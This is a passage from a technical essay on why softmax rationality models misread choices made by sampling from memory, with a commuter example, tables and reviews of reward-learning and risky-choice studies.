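When the commuter's payoffs grew tenfold, she still decided by recalling four days, and her choices stayed the same. A learner that refitted softmax with the new payoff gap would lower its estimate of β from 1.67 to 0.167.

The general relationship appears when the two options are almost equally good. For a small gap, the sampling formula gives

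Φ(√k Δ / σ) ≈ ½ + 0.399 √k Δ / σ

where 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. Softmax gives

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) ≈ ½ + βΔ / 4

and the two agree if

β ≈ 1.6 √k / σ.

The table uses 1.6 for the constant, but it rises slowly as the gap grows. The constant is 1.67 when the commuter takes the better road 84% of the time and 1.88 when she takes it 97.7% of the time.

| Days recalled (k) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 8 | σ = 20 |
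|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3.19 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 6.38 | 3.19 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The fitted β therefore depends on both effort and the spread of the payoffs. Someone who recalls four days of traffic with a spread of 2 gets the same β as someone who recalls one day with a spread of 1, so the learner cannot tell their choices apart. If everyone had a fixed habit of recalling k days, the product βσ would be a trait of the person, but β would still change with the spread σ.

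### Carrying β to a new task

Suppose a learner measures β in one task, where the person takes k₁ samples and the spread is σ₁, and then uses it in a second task with k₂ and σ₂. For small gaps,

estimated gap ≈ true gap × √(k₂/k₁) × σ₁/σ₂

so a learner that calibrates on predictable roads will underestimate gaps between unpredictable ones. That is why a learner that kept β at 1.67 in the tenfold problem inferred a gap of 1 instead of 10. The error also runs the other way. A learner that calibrates in the new job, with β at 0.167, will infer a gap of 10 on a day off, when the true gap is 1.

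Researchers often set β to 1 in reward learning instead of measuring it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether measuring it helps. Simulated people moved around a grid of coloured cells and gave feedback through demonstrations of a good path, comparisons between two paths, and decisions about when to stop a robot. The learner fitted β from 20 pieces of feedback about four known rewards, then received five about an unknown reward. The study compared it with a learner that assumed β = 1 and one that had the true model of the person. When the simulated people followed softmax, the learner that fitted β did about as well as the one with the true model. It did much better than the one that assumed β = 1 when these people were very noisy.

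They then gave the simulated people systematic biases. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people, whose fitted β was nearly the same whichever reward they pursued, but not with optimists and pessimists, whose β varied more from reward to reward. Even a stable β didn't guarantee success. For extremely short-sighted people, β hardly varied and softmax could match their behaviour closely, but so many rewards explained the behaviour equally well that the learner could not pick out the right one.

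None of these people chose by sampling, but a sampler resembles the optimists in one respect. The spread of her samples is measured in utility, so it depends on the reward she is pursuing. If the calibration task asks her to choose the most scenic road, and the scenery is the same every day, her samples have almost no spread and the fitted β is very high. That β would be useless for interpreting her choices about travel time.

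Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a choice is worth d units less to the person than the best option, a softmax learner gives it a probability of at most exp(−βd) under the true reward. For d = 1, that limit is 19% when β is 1.67, but about one in 18 million when β is 16.7. A learner that can shrink its estimates of the reward gaps between options will do so, but if it must choose among rewards of a fixed size, a single slip may lead it to reject the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side, though a low β makes a learner that estimates sizes exaggerate the gaps.

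In a small test with real people, seven users gave demonstrations and comparisons for five rewards, and the learner fitted β on four of the rewards to infer the fifth. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, which slippery controls made difficult, but made little difference with the comparisons, where users made few mistakes. This supports using a different β for different kinds of feedback, but it is little evidence about transfer between unlike tasks.

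*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods for inferring rewards from behaviour still require the designer to specify β. It tested its method with four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. The effect of a wrong β depended on the amount of data. With more demonstrations, β explained more of the variation in the results, so collecting more data of the same kind did not make the choice of β unimportant.

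### Pooling tasks can reverse a ranking

A wrong β in a single task mainly distorts the size of the gaps between the options' inferred rewards. A learner that combines tasks can also rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose the commuter can take a train, a bus or a car, and recalls four separate days for each option in a choice.

| Pair | True gap | σ | Share taking the better option | Log-odds |
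|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train against bus | 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 3.76 |
| Car against bus | 2 | 8 | 69.1% | 0.81 |
| Car against train | 1 | about 8 | 59.9% | 0.40 |

A learner that sees only the first two pairs and assumes one β will estimate that the train's advantage over the bus is about 4.7 times the car's. It will therefore rank the train first, although the car is better by 1 unit.

The error shows up when the commuter chooses directly between the car and the train. Under softmax, log-odds must add up along a chain of pairs, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so the first two pairs imply log-odds of 3.76 − 0.81 = 2.95 in favour of the train. She should then take the train 95% of the time, but she takes it 40% of the time. Ten direct choices are usually enough to detect the error. If softmax were right, she would take the train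 seven times or fewer in about 1% of such sets of ten, but she actually does so in 99% of them.

Finding out which option is better takes longer. She chooses the car over the train 59.9% of the time, and it takes about 100 direct choices for that rate to be two standard errors above one half. If the learner pools those 100 choices with 100 from each of the other pairs and fits one β to everything, it still ranks the train first, because the train wins about 138 choices in total and the car about 129. The car would overtake the train only with more than about 145 direct choices. To find out whether the car is better than the train, the learner should therefore use how often she chooses one over the other, and treat the conflict with the other pairs as a sign that β is not shared.

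*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* runs a similar check on artificial agents that choose between objects. It fits scores to three quarters of the data and tests whether they predict which object an agent selects more often in the remaining pairs. This check would detect the mistake about the car, because the predicted preference is in the wrong direction, but it would miss a β that distorts only the size of a preference.

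### When noise looks like taste

Researchers who study risky choice usually estimate β together with parameters that describe utility, and a change in β can offset a change in those parameters. With u(x) = x^α, the gap between $50 and $100 is 50 units if α = 1 but only 2.9 units if α = ½. β has to be 17 times larger in the second case to predict the same choices between those amounts. β is therefore a poor guide to which of two people is more consistent when their estimated α differs.

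*Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons* (Zilker, 2022) cites several studies of this interdependence, including one in which the estimated parameters of the same theory changed substantially with the choice rule. Its simulations show how much of a theory's prediction can concern only how consistently people choose, rather than which option they prefer. In one example, a person chooses between a 20% chance of $4 and a 25% chance of $3. With standard parameter values, expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory both favour the $4 gamble, by 0.02 and 0.12 units respectively. If people make a constant 10% of errors, both theories predict that they will take it 90% of the time. Under softmax with β = 5, the predictions are about 52% and 65%. An analyst free to refit β for this problem alone could make expected utility theory match prospect theory by setting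 β about six times higher.

Unmodelled noise can also distort the utility parameters. Bhatia and Loomes simulated people whose α varied from choice to choice and who also made softmax errors, then fitted a model that allowed only for the softmax errors. The fit underestimated the caution of very cautious people and made people who were risk-neutral on average look cautious. In a second set of simulations, people who weighted probabilities correctly on average appeared to overweight small ones. Fits that allowed for both kinds of noise recovered the right values.

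The same confusion affects comparisons between people. In Bhatia and Loomes's example, a man chooses an even chance of $10 over a sure $5 on 53% of occasions and a woman does so on 47%. If his α varies and hers doesn't, these percentages fit an average α of about 0.9 for him and 0.95 for her, which makes him the more cautious of the two even though he takes the gamble more often.

Sampling noise can also produce false risk attitudes, as the formulas for Busemeyer's gambles show. A sampler with linear utility who recalls four outcomes chooses a sure 3 cents over the low-variance gamble 88% of the time, which gives a β of 0.68 when utility is measured in cents. She chooses the sure 3 cents over the high-variance gamble only 55% of the time. A learner that keeps the same β infers a utility gap of 0.3 cents and concludes that the high-variance gamble is worth 2.7 cents to her, even though its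 average payoff is zero. When the sure payoff is a loss of 3 cents, the same reasoning gives the gamble a value of −2.7 cents. The learner would decide from the gains alone that she likes risk, and from the losses alone that she dislikes it, although she is indifferent to it.

Helzner discusses two related warnings from economics. Nathaniel Wilcox argued in 2011 that softmax coefficients are not comparable between contexts unless the analyst rescales utility in each one. Setting the worst outcome in a context to 0 and the best to 1 divides the gap by the range of payoffs, much as the sampling formula divides it by the spread. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that softmax with a fixed coefficient may predict that a more cautious person will take more risks.

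For example, when the choice is between a sure $9 and an even chance of $16 or $4, and β is 50, a person with α = 0.25 takes the gamble 22% of the time, but a more cautious person with α = 0.1 takes it 36% of the time. The lower α shrinks the utility gap between the two options, which brings softmax closer to random choice. Sampling avoids this problem because the spread of the gamble's utilities shrinks too. The first person takes the gamble when more than 54% of her imagined outcomes are $16, and the second when more than 57% are. With equal sample sizes, the more cautious person therefore never takes it more often.

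### How consistency varies in people and language models

If β measured a lasting trait, people who were consistent in one task would tend to be consistent in others. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* tested this in a preregistered study of about 550 people, comparing the parameters that play the role of β across several tasks. These parameters did not generalize robustly. Even the most closely related pair had a correlation of only 0.23 in absolute value, which rose to 0.35 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.43) after the analysis allowed for estimation error in each person's β. At 0.35, one parameter accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

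This result fits poorly with softmax with a personal β, but it doesn't fit the simplest sampling model either. If each person had a fixed k and a task had the same spread for everyone, moving to a new task would multiply every β by the same factor and leave the correlation at 1. People must also differ in how their effort, experience of the payoffs or strategy changes between tasks. Strategy may matter a good deal, because the two most closely related tasks, a bandit task and an "explore" task, can both involve trying out options to learn about them, and fitting β treats those choices as noise. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* similarly concludes that the same parameter can reflect different mental processes in different learning tasks.

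Estimates also change when the same people face similar choices again. Bhatia and Loomes cite studies that fitted utility theories to choices made at two different times and found that a person's estimated preferences were correlated but not identical. The fitted models allowed only for response noise, so some of the change could come from noise they left out.

Helzner measured a softmax coefficient in two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models sorted insurance claims and chose between gambles on urns, each at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. GPT-4o's coefficient fell as temperature rose in both tasks, and in the urn task it fell from about 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. Helzner detected no trend for Claude, but this isn't evidence that there was none. In the insurance task, the study could reliably detect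 only falls of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall was about 25.

Helzner also set a different prior on the coefficient for each task, so that a simulated agent would pick the best option a little over three quarters of the time. The prior median was about 20 for the claims and 33 for the urns, where it had to be higher because the gambles differed less in expected utility. Helzner therefore compares coefficients only within one design, and warns against reading them as general scores for rationality. In both tasks, a language model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose based on those assessments. The coefficient describes the two steps together, so a change in it could come from either.

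### Fitting β separately for each context

Softmax can still describe a sampler's choices closely if the learner fits a new β whenever k or σ changes, at least when the sampler's payoff differences are roughly normal. This works well for predicting choices in a context the learner has already seen.

If a reward learner fits β separately in each context, it cannot tell whether a weak preference reflects a small gap or a lot of noise, because choices reveal only the product βΔ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a task where the learner already knows what the person values. For a sampler, the calibration task must also have the same k and σ as the task of interest.

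Calibration also takes a lot of data. If the learner knows the true gap and the person takes the better option 84% of the time, the learner needs about 270 choices to bring the standard error of β down to 10% of its value. With 20 choices, it is about 37%. The learner has to repeat the calibration in every context, and β may change during calibration if the person gets tired or changes how hard she thinks.

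Offering the same sure payment in every context also fixes the scale. For example, the learner can vary a toll on the valley road until the commuter takes each road half the time. If her payoff differences are symmetric, the toll then equals the gap, whatever k and σ are. A larger spread still means that the learner needs more choices to estimate the gap precisely. With k = 4 and 100 choices close to the balancing point, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.13 units when σ = 2 and 1.3 units when σ = 20.

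If every pair of options has its own β, the learner has more unknowns than observations. For example, four roads form six pairs, which give six choice frequencies. But six values of β and three independent utility gaps make nine unknowns, or eight once the unit of utility is fixed. The learner can still tell which road is chosen more often in each pair, but not how much better that road is.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets β depend on the situation. The parameters for reward and for mistakes are then redundant unless several people share the same reward, so the paper assumes that they do. The learner can then use differences in their behaviour to learn about their mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for players given the same objective in a game, but not for commuters with their own tastes in scenery and risk.

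Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go as far as setting β separately for each comparison between two responses. A language model estimates the probability D that the response a person chose reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and a controls how sharply β falls once D passes it. They tested this on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained this way preferred biased answers less often than models trained without the adjustment.

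This shows that a varying β can be useful when a learner has outside information about which answers to distrust. But Horter and colleagues make β depend on the answer the person chose, so it no longer describes how noisy the choice was. Suppose response A is better by 2 units, and β is 0.9 if the person picks A and 0.1 if she picks B. The formula then gives A a probability of 86% and B a probability of 45%, which add up to more than 1. The method is better understood as a way of reweighting observations, which is how Horter and colleagues describe it. For a sampler, β should fall when the options' payoffs are hard to compare, whichever option she chooses.

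## Mistakes about rare outcomes

A learner that fits a new β in every context can predict a sampler well as long as her payoff differences are roughly normal. Rare outcomes break that condition, because a small sample usually leaves them out altogether. If an outcome has probability p, and a person draws k independent samples that reflect real frequencies, she misses it with probability

(1 − p)^k

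A person who draws seven mental samples has a slightly better than even chance of including something that happens one day in ten. For something that happens one day in a hundred, she needs 69 samples to have a better than even chance.

Suppose the commuter finds a shortcut. On 99 days in 100 she gains 1 unit over her usual road, and on the remaining day she has an accident and loses 200. The shortcut's expected value is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so she should avoid it. If she decides by recalling five days, she takes it whenever none of the five includes an accident, which happens 95.1% of the time (0.99⁵). A softmax chooser with β = 1 would take it 27% of the time.

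### What a softmax learner infers from the shortcut

Let x be the utility of the accident, and suppose the learner knows everything else: the accident's probability, the gain on other days and how often the commuter takes the shortcut. Under softmax, the log-odds of taking it equal β times its expected utility:

ln(0.951 / 0.049) = β(0.99 + 0.01x)

The left side is about 2.97, so

x ≈ 297/β − 99

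With β = 1, the learner infers that an accident has a utility of about +198, which would mean that the commuter enjoys accidents. With β = 3, it infers a utility of about 0. Raising β further brings x closer to −99, but no positive β takes it below that. The commuter takes the shortcut more often than not, so softmax requires the shortcut's expected utility to be positive, and a loss above 99 would make it negative. The learner therefore ranks the two roads wrongly.

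Even a learner with the correct model could not infer from these choices how large the loss from an accident is. One accident among five remembered days outweighs the four good days if the loss exceeds 4 units, so the commuter takes the shortcut 95.1% of the time whether the loss is 5 units, 200 or two million.

Varying a toll measures the gap correctly when payoff differences are symmetric, but it fails here too. The commuter takes the shortcut 95.1% of the time with any toll below 1, and never with any toll above 1. The learner would conclude that the shortcut is worth 1 unit, as if accidents never happened. To find the size of the loss, the learner could instead raise the gain on ordinary days. Once that gain passes 50, a quarter of the loss from an accident, four good days outweigh one accident, and the commuter takes the shortcut 99.9% of the time.

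### Sampling the outcomes that matter most

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that someone who can imagine only a few outcomes shouldn't imagine them at their real frequencies. They use the example of Russian roulette, with a gain of 1 for surviving and a loss of a billion for dying. Someone who imagines k outcomes at their real frequencies will play if she survives in all of them, which has probability (5/6)^k, so she needs 51 samples to refuse 99.99% of the time.

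Many real risks are much rarer. If riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss, the expected loss is about 1,000 units. The chance of overlooking the disaster in n samples is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ (the manuscript prints one minus this). A person would need almost 700,000 samples to have a 50% chance of considering the disaster.

Lieder and colleagues propose that people use something like importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating averages from few draws. It works as follows:

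1. Draw outcomes from a distribution q that may differ from the true distribution p.
2. Give each drawn outcome a weight of p/q, so that outcomes drawn too often count for less.
3. Add up the weighted utilities and divide by the sum of the weights.

Let Δu(o) be how much better or worse off the action leaves her in outcome o, and E[Δu] its true average. With k draws, the variance of the estimate is approximately

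(1/k) Σ p(o)² (Δu(o) − E[Δu])² / q(o)

At the best q, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot reduce the variance. This requires the ratio of p(o) |Δu(o) − E[Δu]| to q(o) to be the same for every outcome, so

q(o) ∝ p(o) |Δu(o) − E[Δu]|

The person can't use this formula directly, because E[Δu] is what she wants to find out. Lieder and colleagues replace it with the average from similar past decisions, or with zero if she has no idea. With zero, she imagines each outcome in proportion to p(o) |Δu(o)|, which is utility-weighted sampling. The weights are then proportional to 1/|Δu(o)|, and her estimate becomes

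(samples in favour − samples against) / Σ 1/|Δu(oᵢ)|

The denominator is always positive, so the decision maker can choose whether to act by counting the imagined outcomes for and against acting. In Russian roulette, death accounts for more than 99.99% of the outcomes she imagines, so one sample is enough to decide. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance comes to mind about 99.9% of the time.

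Utility-weighted sampling also works for rare gains. Lieder and colleagues consider a choice between a sure $1 and a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1. A person who draws two utility-weighted samples of the difference between the options takes the ticket about 84% of the time. Two representative samples would include a win only 19% of the time.

### When extreme outcomes count for too much

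On the shortcut, accidents contribute 0.01 × 200 = 2 to the total weight and good days contribute 0.99, so about 67% of the commuter's samples are accidents. With five samples, the commuter takes the shortcut 21% of the time. A softmax learner with β = 1 would infer from this that an accident has a reward of about −234.

That estimate is slightly too high, but counting does not itself favour extreme outcomes. The share of favourable samples is the expected gain divided by the sum of expected gain and expected loss, so it exceeds one half exactly when the action is worth taking. With one sample, the choice follows Luce's rule, using the expected gain and expected loss as weights.

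The exaggeration appears when the commuter values each option separately, as Lieder and colleagues assume people do when they name a price or choose from experience. With few samples, the weights do not fully correct for how often extreme outcomes come to mind. If she estimates the shortcut's value from five samples, her estimate averages −28, while the true value is −1.01. Most of the difference comes from the 13% of cases in which all five samples are accidents and she values the shortcut at −200.

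Now suppose her usual road is closed, and she must choose between the shortcut and a toll road that costs 10 units for certain. She pays the toll on the 13% of occasions when she imagines five accidents. If the accident costs 200 units, softmax with β = 1 predicts that she would pay about 0.01% of the time, so the learner infers that the accident costs about 910. If the toll were 100 units, she would still pay it 13% of the time, and the learner would infer that the accident costs about 9,900.

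Simulations by Lieder and colleagues show similar errors in valuing lottery tickets and insurance. Simulated buyers valued a Powerball ticket at more than twice its expected value over 36% of the time, and overestimated an insured loss by at least a factor of two 64% of the time. A learner that treated these valuations as preferences would greatly overestimate both how much a person loves large wins and how much she dreads large losses.

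### Rare outcomes in decisions from experience

Representative sampling and utility-weighted sampling thus lead a learner to opposite errors. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how much weight people give to rare outcomes by giving 100 students choices between two options. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities (decisions from description). The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, before making one choice for real money (decisions from experience). Each percentage below comes from 25 students, and any unlisted payoff is zero.

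| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose it from description | Chose it from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (80%) | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 4 (20%) | 3 (25%) | 64% | 44% |
| −32 (10%) | −3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| −4 (80%) | −3 for sure | 72% | 44% |
| 32 (10%) | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 32 (2.5%) | 3 (25%) | 64% | 12% |

In the first and fourth rows, the rare outcome is getting nothing. In every row, students who learned from experience gave the rare outcome less weight than students who read about it, though the difference in the second row could be due to chance. Researchers call this pattern the description–experience gap.

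A learner that ignored the gap would draw different conclusions from the two groups. If it treated each group as a single softmax chooser with β = 1, it would estimate the value of the loss of 32 as −36 from the described choices and −21 from the experienced ones. It would estimate the value of the gain of 32 as 29 from the described choices and 16 from the experienced ones.

The students who pressed buttons drew a median of 15 samples across both options, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Small samples make this likely even without bias in memory. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010) calculate in *Decisions from experience* that with ten draws and a probability of 10%, a person never sees the outcome 35% of the time, sees it once 39% of the time and sees it more than once 26% of the time. When the rare outcome was good, the students chose the option containing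 it 23% of the time if they had seen it less often than expected and 58% otherwise. When it was bad, the figures were 92% and 50%.

Hertwig and Pleskac review five later studies in which people typically took 9 to 19 draws. When one experiment raised payoffs tenfold, people took about 33 draws, three times as many as with ordinary payoffs. If they split their draws equally between the options, the increase would lower the chance of missing a 10% outcome from about 56% to 18%. The chance of missing a 1% outcome would fall only from about 95% to 85%, so people would still usually miss very rare outcomes.

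Hertwig and Pleskac also accept Fox and Hadar's 2006 objection that prospect theory can account for decisions from experience if it uses the frequencies people saw instead of the true ones. A student who has never seen the −32 isn't underweighting it in her mind, because she doesn't know it exists. A learner that has a record of what the person saw can therefore replace the true probabilities with the observed ones. But such a record would not show that the commuter, who knows accidents happen, failed to recall one.

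### The best and worst outcomes

The evidence that people give extreme outcomes extra weight comes mainly from gambles with two equally likely outcomes, neither of which is rare. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) found that people who learned such gambles from experience took more risks for gains than for losses, the reverse of what people usually do when gambles are described to them.

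Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, connected this pattern to memory. Their participants chose repeatedly between doors on a screen. In the first experiment, one pair of doors offered a sure 20 points or an even chance of 40 or nothing, and a second pair offered the same amounts as losses. The second experiment added 40 points to every outcome, so the losing pair now offered the same choice that the winning pair had offered in the first experiment.

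According to Lieder and colleagues' figures for the last block of each experiment, people took this gamble 45% of the time in the first but only 14% in the second. The 40 points were the best outcome in the first experiment, and the zero was the worst in the second. Softmax with fixed utilities and a fixed β predicts the same share in both. A learner in which only β could change would still not explain why people's noise depended so strongly on the outcomes behind the other doors.

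Utility-weighted sampling can explain this. In the first experiment, the average outcome was close to zero, so 40 was far from it and came to mind easily. In the second, the average was close to 40, so zero was the outlier. Madan and colleagues also asked people which outcome of each door came to mind first and how often each had occurred. People tended to recall the extreme outcome first and to overestimate its frequency, although both outcomes were equally likely.

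Lieder and colleagues looked for the same bias outside gambling. They asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, then excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they overestimated its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 but thought that only about half as many people had moved home as really had. The extreme events were mostly also rare, so this result alone cannot separate the effect of extremity from that of rarity. The experiment with doors can separate them because its outcomes were equally likely.

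These results are stronger evidence that people give extra weight to extreme outcomes than that the exact formula is right. When Lieder and colleagues fitted versions of their model to different experiments, the estimated number of samples ranged from 1 to 10, and the share of purely random choices from 0% to 64%. Holwerda and Newell, in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, point out that accounts also disagree about which outcomes get extra weight. Some give it only to the best and worst outcomes, while others, including utility-weighted sampling, give more weight to any outcome the further it lies from the centre. Only the second kind would give extra weight to, for example, a serious accident that is not the worst one a driver can remember.

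### Outcomes that are both rare and extreme

The commuter's accident is both rare and the worst thing that can happen on her journey. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested the influences of rarity and extremeness together with 250 students, nine of whom they excluded for doing badly on easy choices. For one group, the rare outcome was a gain or loss of 40, the best or worst result in the experiment. For the other, it was zero, in the middle of the range. After each choice, students saw the outcomes of both options.

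The table shows how often they chose the gamble rather than its average value for sure. The last column shows how often someone would choose the gamble if they recalled three of its past outcomes at random, using 0.9³ = 72.9%.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Observed | Three random memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 40, 10% chance of 0 | 36 | 91.3% | 72.9% |
| 90% chance of −40, 10% chance of 0 | −36 | 6.7% | 27.1% |
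| 10% chance of 40, 90% chance of 0 | 4 | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| 10% chance of −40, 90% chance of 0 | −4 | 79.1% | 72.9% |

People underweighted the rare outcome in all four cases. In the last two rows, where the rare outcome was also extreme, the effect was 12 to 18 percentage points smaller but did not reverse. Random recall predicts effects of equal size in all four cases. Mason and colleagues reproduced the pattern better by raising the chance that extreme outcomes entered the sample of three.

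The students knew about the rare outcome but gave it little weight in their choices. The percentages come from the second half of the experiment, by which time each student had seen the payoffs of both options in at least 144 decisions. The rare outcome had therefore appeared about 14 times on average, so students had plenty of memories of it.

### How search can imitate a distorted view of probability

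People can also appear to underweight or overweight rare outcomes because of how they search and compare. Hof, Zilker and Pachur (2025), in *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice*, simulated 24 strategies on 60 choices between a sure payoff and a gamble. The strategies differed in how often the person switched between options while sampling, how much evidence she required before choosing, and which of two comparison rules she used:

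- Under the roundwise rule, she compares the average payoffs from one short run of draws on each option, records which option won and starts another round. She stops when one option leads by enough wins.
- Under the summary rule, she keeps a running total of each option's payoffs and stops when the totals differ by enough.

Hof and colleagues then fitted cumulative prospect theory to the simulated choices, using the frequencies each simulated person had seen. Although none of the strategies distorted probabilities, roundwise comparison with frequent switching looked like underweighting of rare outcomes in the fits, and summary comparison with infrequent switching looked like overweighting.

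The shortcut example shows why roundwise comparison has this effect. If the commuter compares the roads one day at a time, the shortcut wins 99% of the rounds. With five-day rounds it wins 95%. It loses more often than it wins only when rounds last at least 69 days, so requiring a larger lead reduces her mistakes only if her rounds are at least that long.

The apparent overweighting arose because simulated choosers who rarely switched between options tended to choose whichever one they sampled first. All payoffs were zero or positive, so sampling an option could raise its total but never lower it, and these choosers often reached their stopping point before seeing much of the other option. When they started with the sure payoff and chose it, they had often seen only one of the gamble's two outcomes, and such a sample cannot affect the shape of the fitted probability curve. The curve therefore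 depended mainly on cases in which they started with the gamble and chose it. It fit those choices by overweighting the gamble's better outcome, although across all the problems they took the gamble only half the time.

To see which rules people might use, Hof and colleagues reanalysed 5,627 choices from earlier experiments. The summary rule correctly predicted 72% of them and the roundwise rule 68%, but their predictions differed in only 18% of cases. In those cases, people who switched less often tended to choose as the roundwise rule predicts. In the simulations, combining infrequent switching with the roundwise rule produced more choices of the better option and less distortion. An earlier analysis by Hills and Hertwig found the opposite association, which Hof and colleagues attribute partly to its smaller dataset and partly to its use of averages instead of totals. The simulations therefore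 show that search can create these biases, but not how much of the bias in real choices comes from search.

### Which direction to expect

The direction of the bias depends on how the person learned about the outcome, how common it is, and how it compares with the other outcomes she has experienced.

| How the person learned about the outcome | Kind of outcome | Weight in her choices | Likely error of a softmax learner |
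|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | Rare, not the best or worst | Much too low | Understates its value or cost |
| Own experience | Rare, and the best or worst | Too low, but less so | Understates it less |
| Own experience | As common as the alternative, and the best or worst | Too high | Overstates it |
| A single description with probabilities | Rare | Usually too high | Overstates it |

The third row applies when a person sees high- and low-value options in the same session, where *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* describes the effect as typical. The last row applies to a single description. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly saw summaries of past outcomes. Although the summaries added accurate information, they made people underweight rare events even more, so giving people statistics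 does not always lead them to give rare outcomes more weight.

Two people can also learn about the same risk in different ways. Hertwig and colleagues describe a childhood vaccine that causes high fever in up to one child in 1,000 and seizures in about one in 14,000. Parents may read these figures, while doctors also rely on what they have seen. At those rates, a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 37% chance of never having seen the fever and a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure. If parents hesitate and doctors don't, a softmax learner that assumes everyone uses the published figures will infer that parents mind the side effects more than doctors do. Giving each group its own β won't correct this error if most parents refuse the vaccine and most doctors recommend it, because changing a positive β cannot change which option softmax favours.

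## How fast mistakes disappear as one option gets better

Suppose the city widens the valley road a little every year. Its average advantage over the hill road grows, but traffic stays as unpredictable as before. Softmax and sampling both predict that the commuter will mistakenly take the hill road less and less often, but at different rates.

The table shows how often she takes the slower road. In both sampling columns, she averages four remembered days, and the daily difference has a spread of σ = 2. In the last column, the differences follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with most days close to the average and a few very far from it.

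| Gap (Δ) | Softmax with β = 1.67 | Sampling, normal differences | Sampling, heavy-tailed differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.66% | 0.13% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.024% | 0.00003% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.000006% | practically never | 0.011% |

Under softmax, the error rate is close to exp(−βΔ) when the gap Δ is large, so each extra unit of gap divides the error rate by about 5.3. When the differences are normally distributed, the error rate falls roughly like exp(−kΔ²/2σ²). The second unit of gap divides it by 7, the third by 17 and the fourth by 43.

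When differences are heavy-tailed, a single extreme day can decide the choice. If the valley road is 5 units better on average, it looks worse only when four remembered days fall short of that average by 20 units in total, and one terrible day usually accounts for nearly all of that shortfall. For large gaps, the error rate is therefore about k times the chance that one day falls short by kΔ, which for this distribution is proportional to 1/(k²Δ³). Doubling the gap from 5 to 10 makes mistakes about nine times rarer, compared with more than 4,000 times rarer under softmax.

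How often she makes mistakes when the gap is large also depends on how she uses her sample. If she recalls five days and takes the road that was faster on most of them, a freak day counts no more than any other. With this rule, at a gap of 5, she makes a mistake about once in 70,000 mornings, compared with once in 1,000 when she averages four days.

### When mistakes stop altogether

Real delays have a limit, so any power law for traffic must eventually fail. Suppose the valley road's lead is always between 5 and 15 minutes. The valley road is then faster in every sample, so the commuter never takes the hill road, even if she recalls only one day. Softmax with β = 1.67 still predicts a mistake on 16% of mornings, because it uses only the average lead, which is ten minutes. Similarly, a person who compares gambles event by event avoids dominated ones because no sampled event favours them.

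In a simple example from Danenberg and Spiegler, a person sees each option's value with a separate error, which is equally likely to be +e or −e. She picks the worse option a quarter of the time if the gap between the true values is smaller than 2e, and never if it is larger.

A softmax learner has no finite best-fitting βΔ for a person who makes no mistakes, because every increase in βΔ makes a perfect record more probable. *Regression and other stories* (2026) illustrates this with data in which every outcome is 0 below some point and 1 above it, so the best-fitting logistic curve has an infinite slope.

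In practice, a prior or correction keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on how many choices the learner has seen. If the learner adds half an imaginary choice of each road to the record, 100 correct choices out of 100 give an estimated βΔ of 5.3, and 1,000 out of 1,000 give 7.6. The estimate would be the same whether the valley road was always 5 minutes faster or always 50.

### Knowing less about the road not taken

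Normal noise can also produce mistakes that disappear very slowly, if a person has more memories of the options she chooses more often. Danenberg and Spiegler model this as a steady state, in which her memories lead her to choose each option exactly as often as it appears in them.

Let q be the probability of choosing the better option, n the total number of memories, and t the gap divided by the standard deviation of one memory. She has nq memories of the better option and n(1 − q) of the worse one. The difference between the two averages then has a variance of 1/(nq) + 1/(n(1 − q)), in units of one memory's variance, which simplifies to 1/(nq(1 − q)). The steady state must therefore satisfy

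q = Φ(t √(nq(1 − q)))

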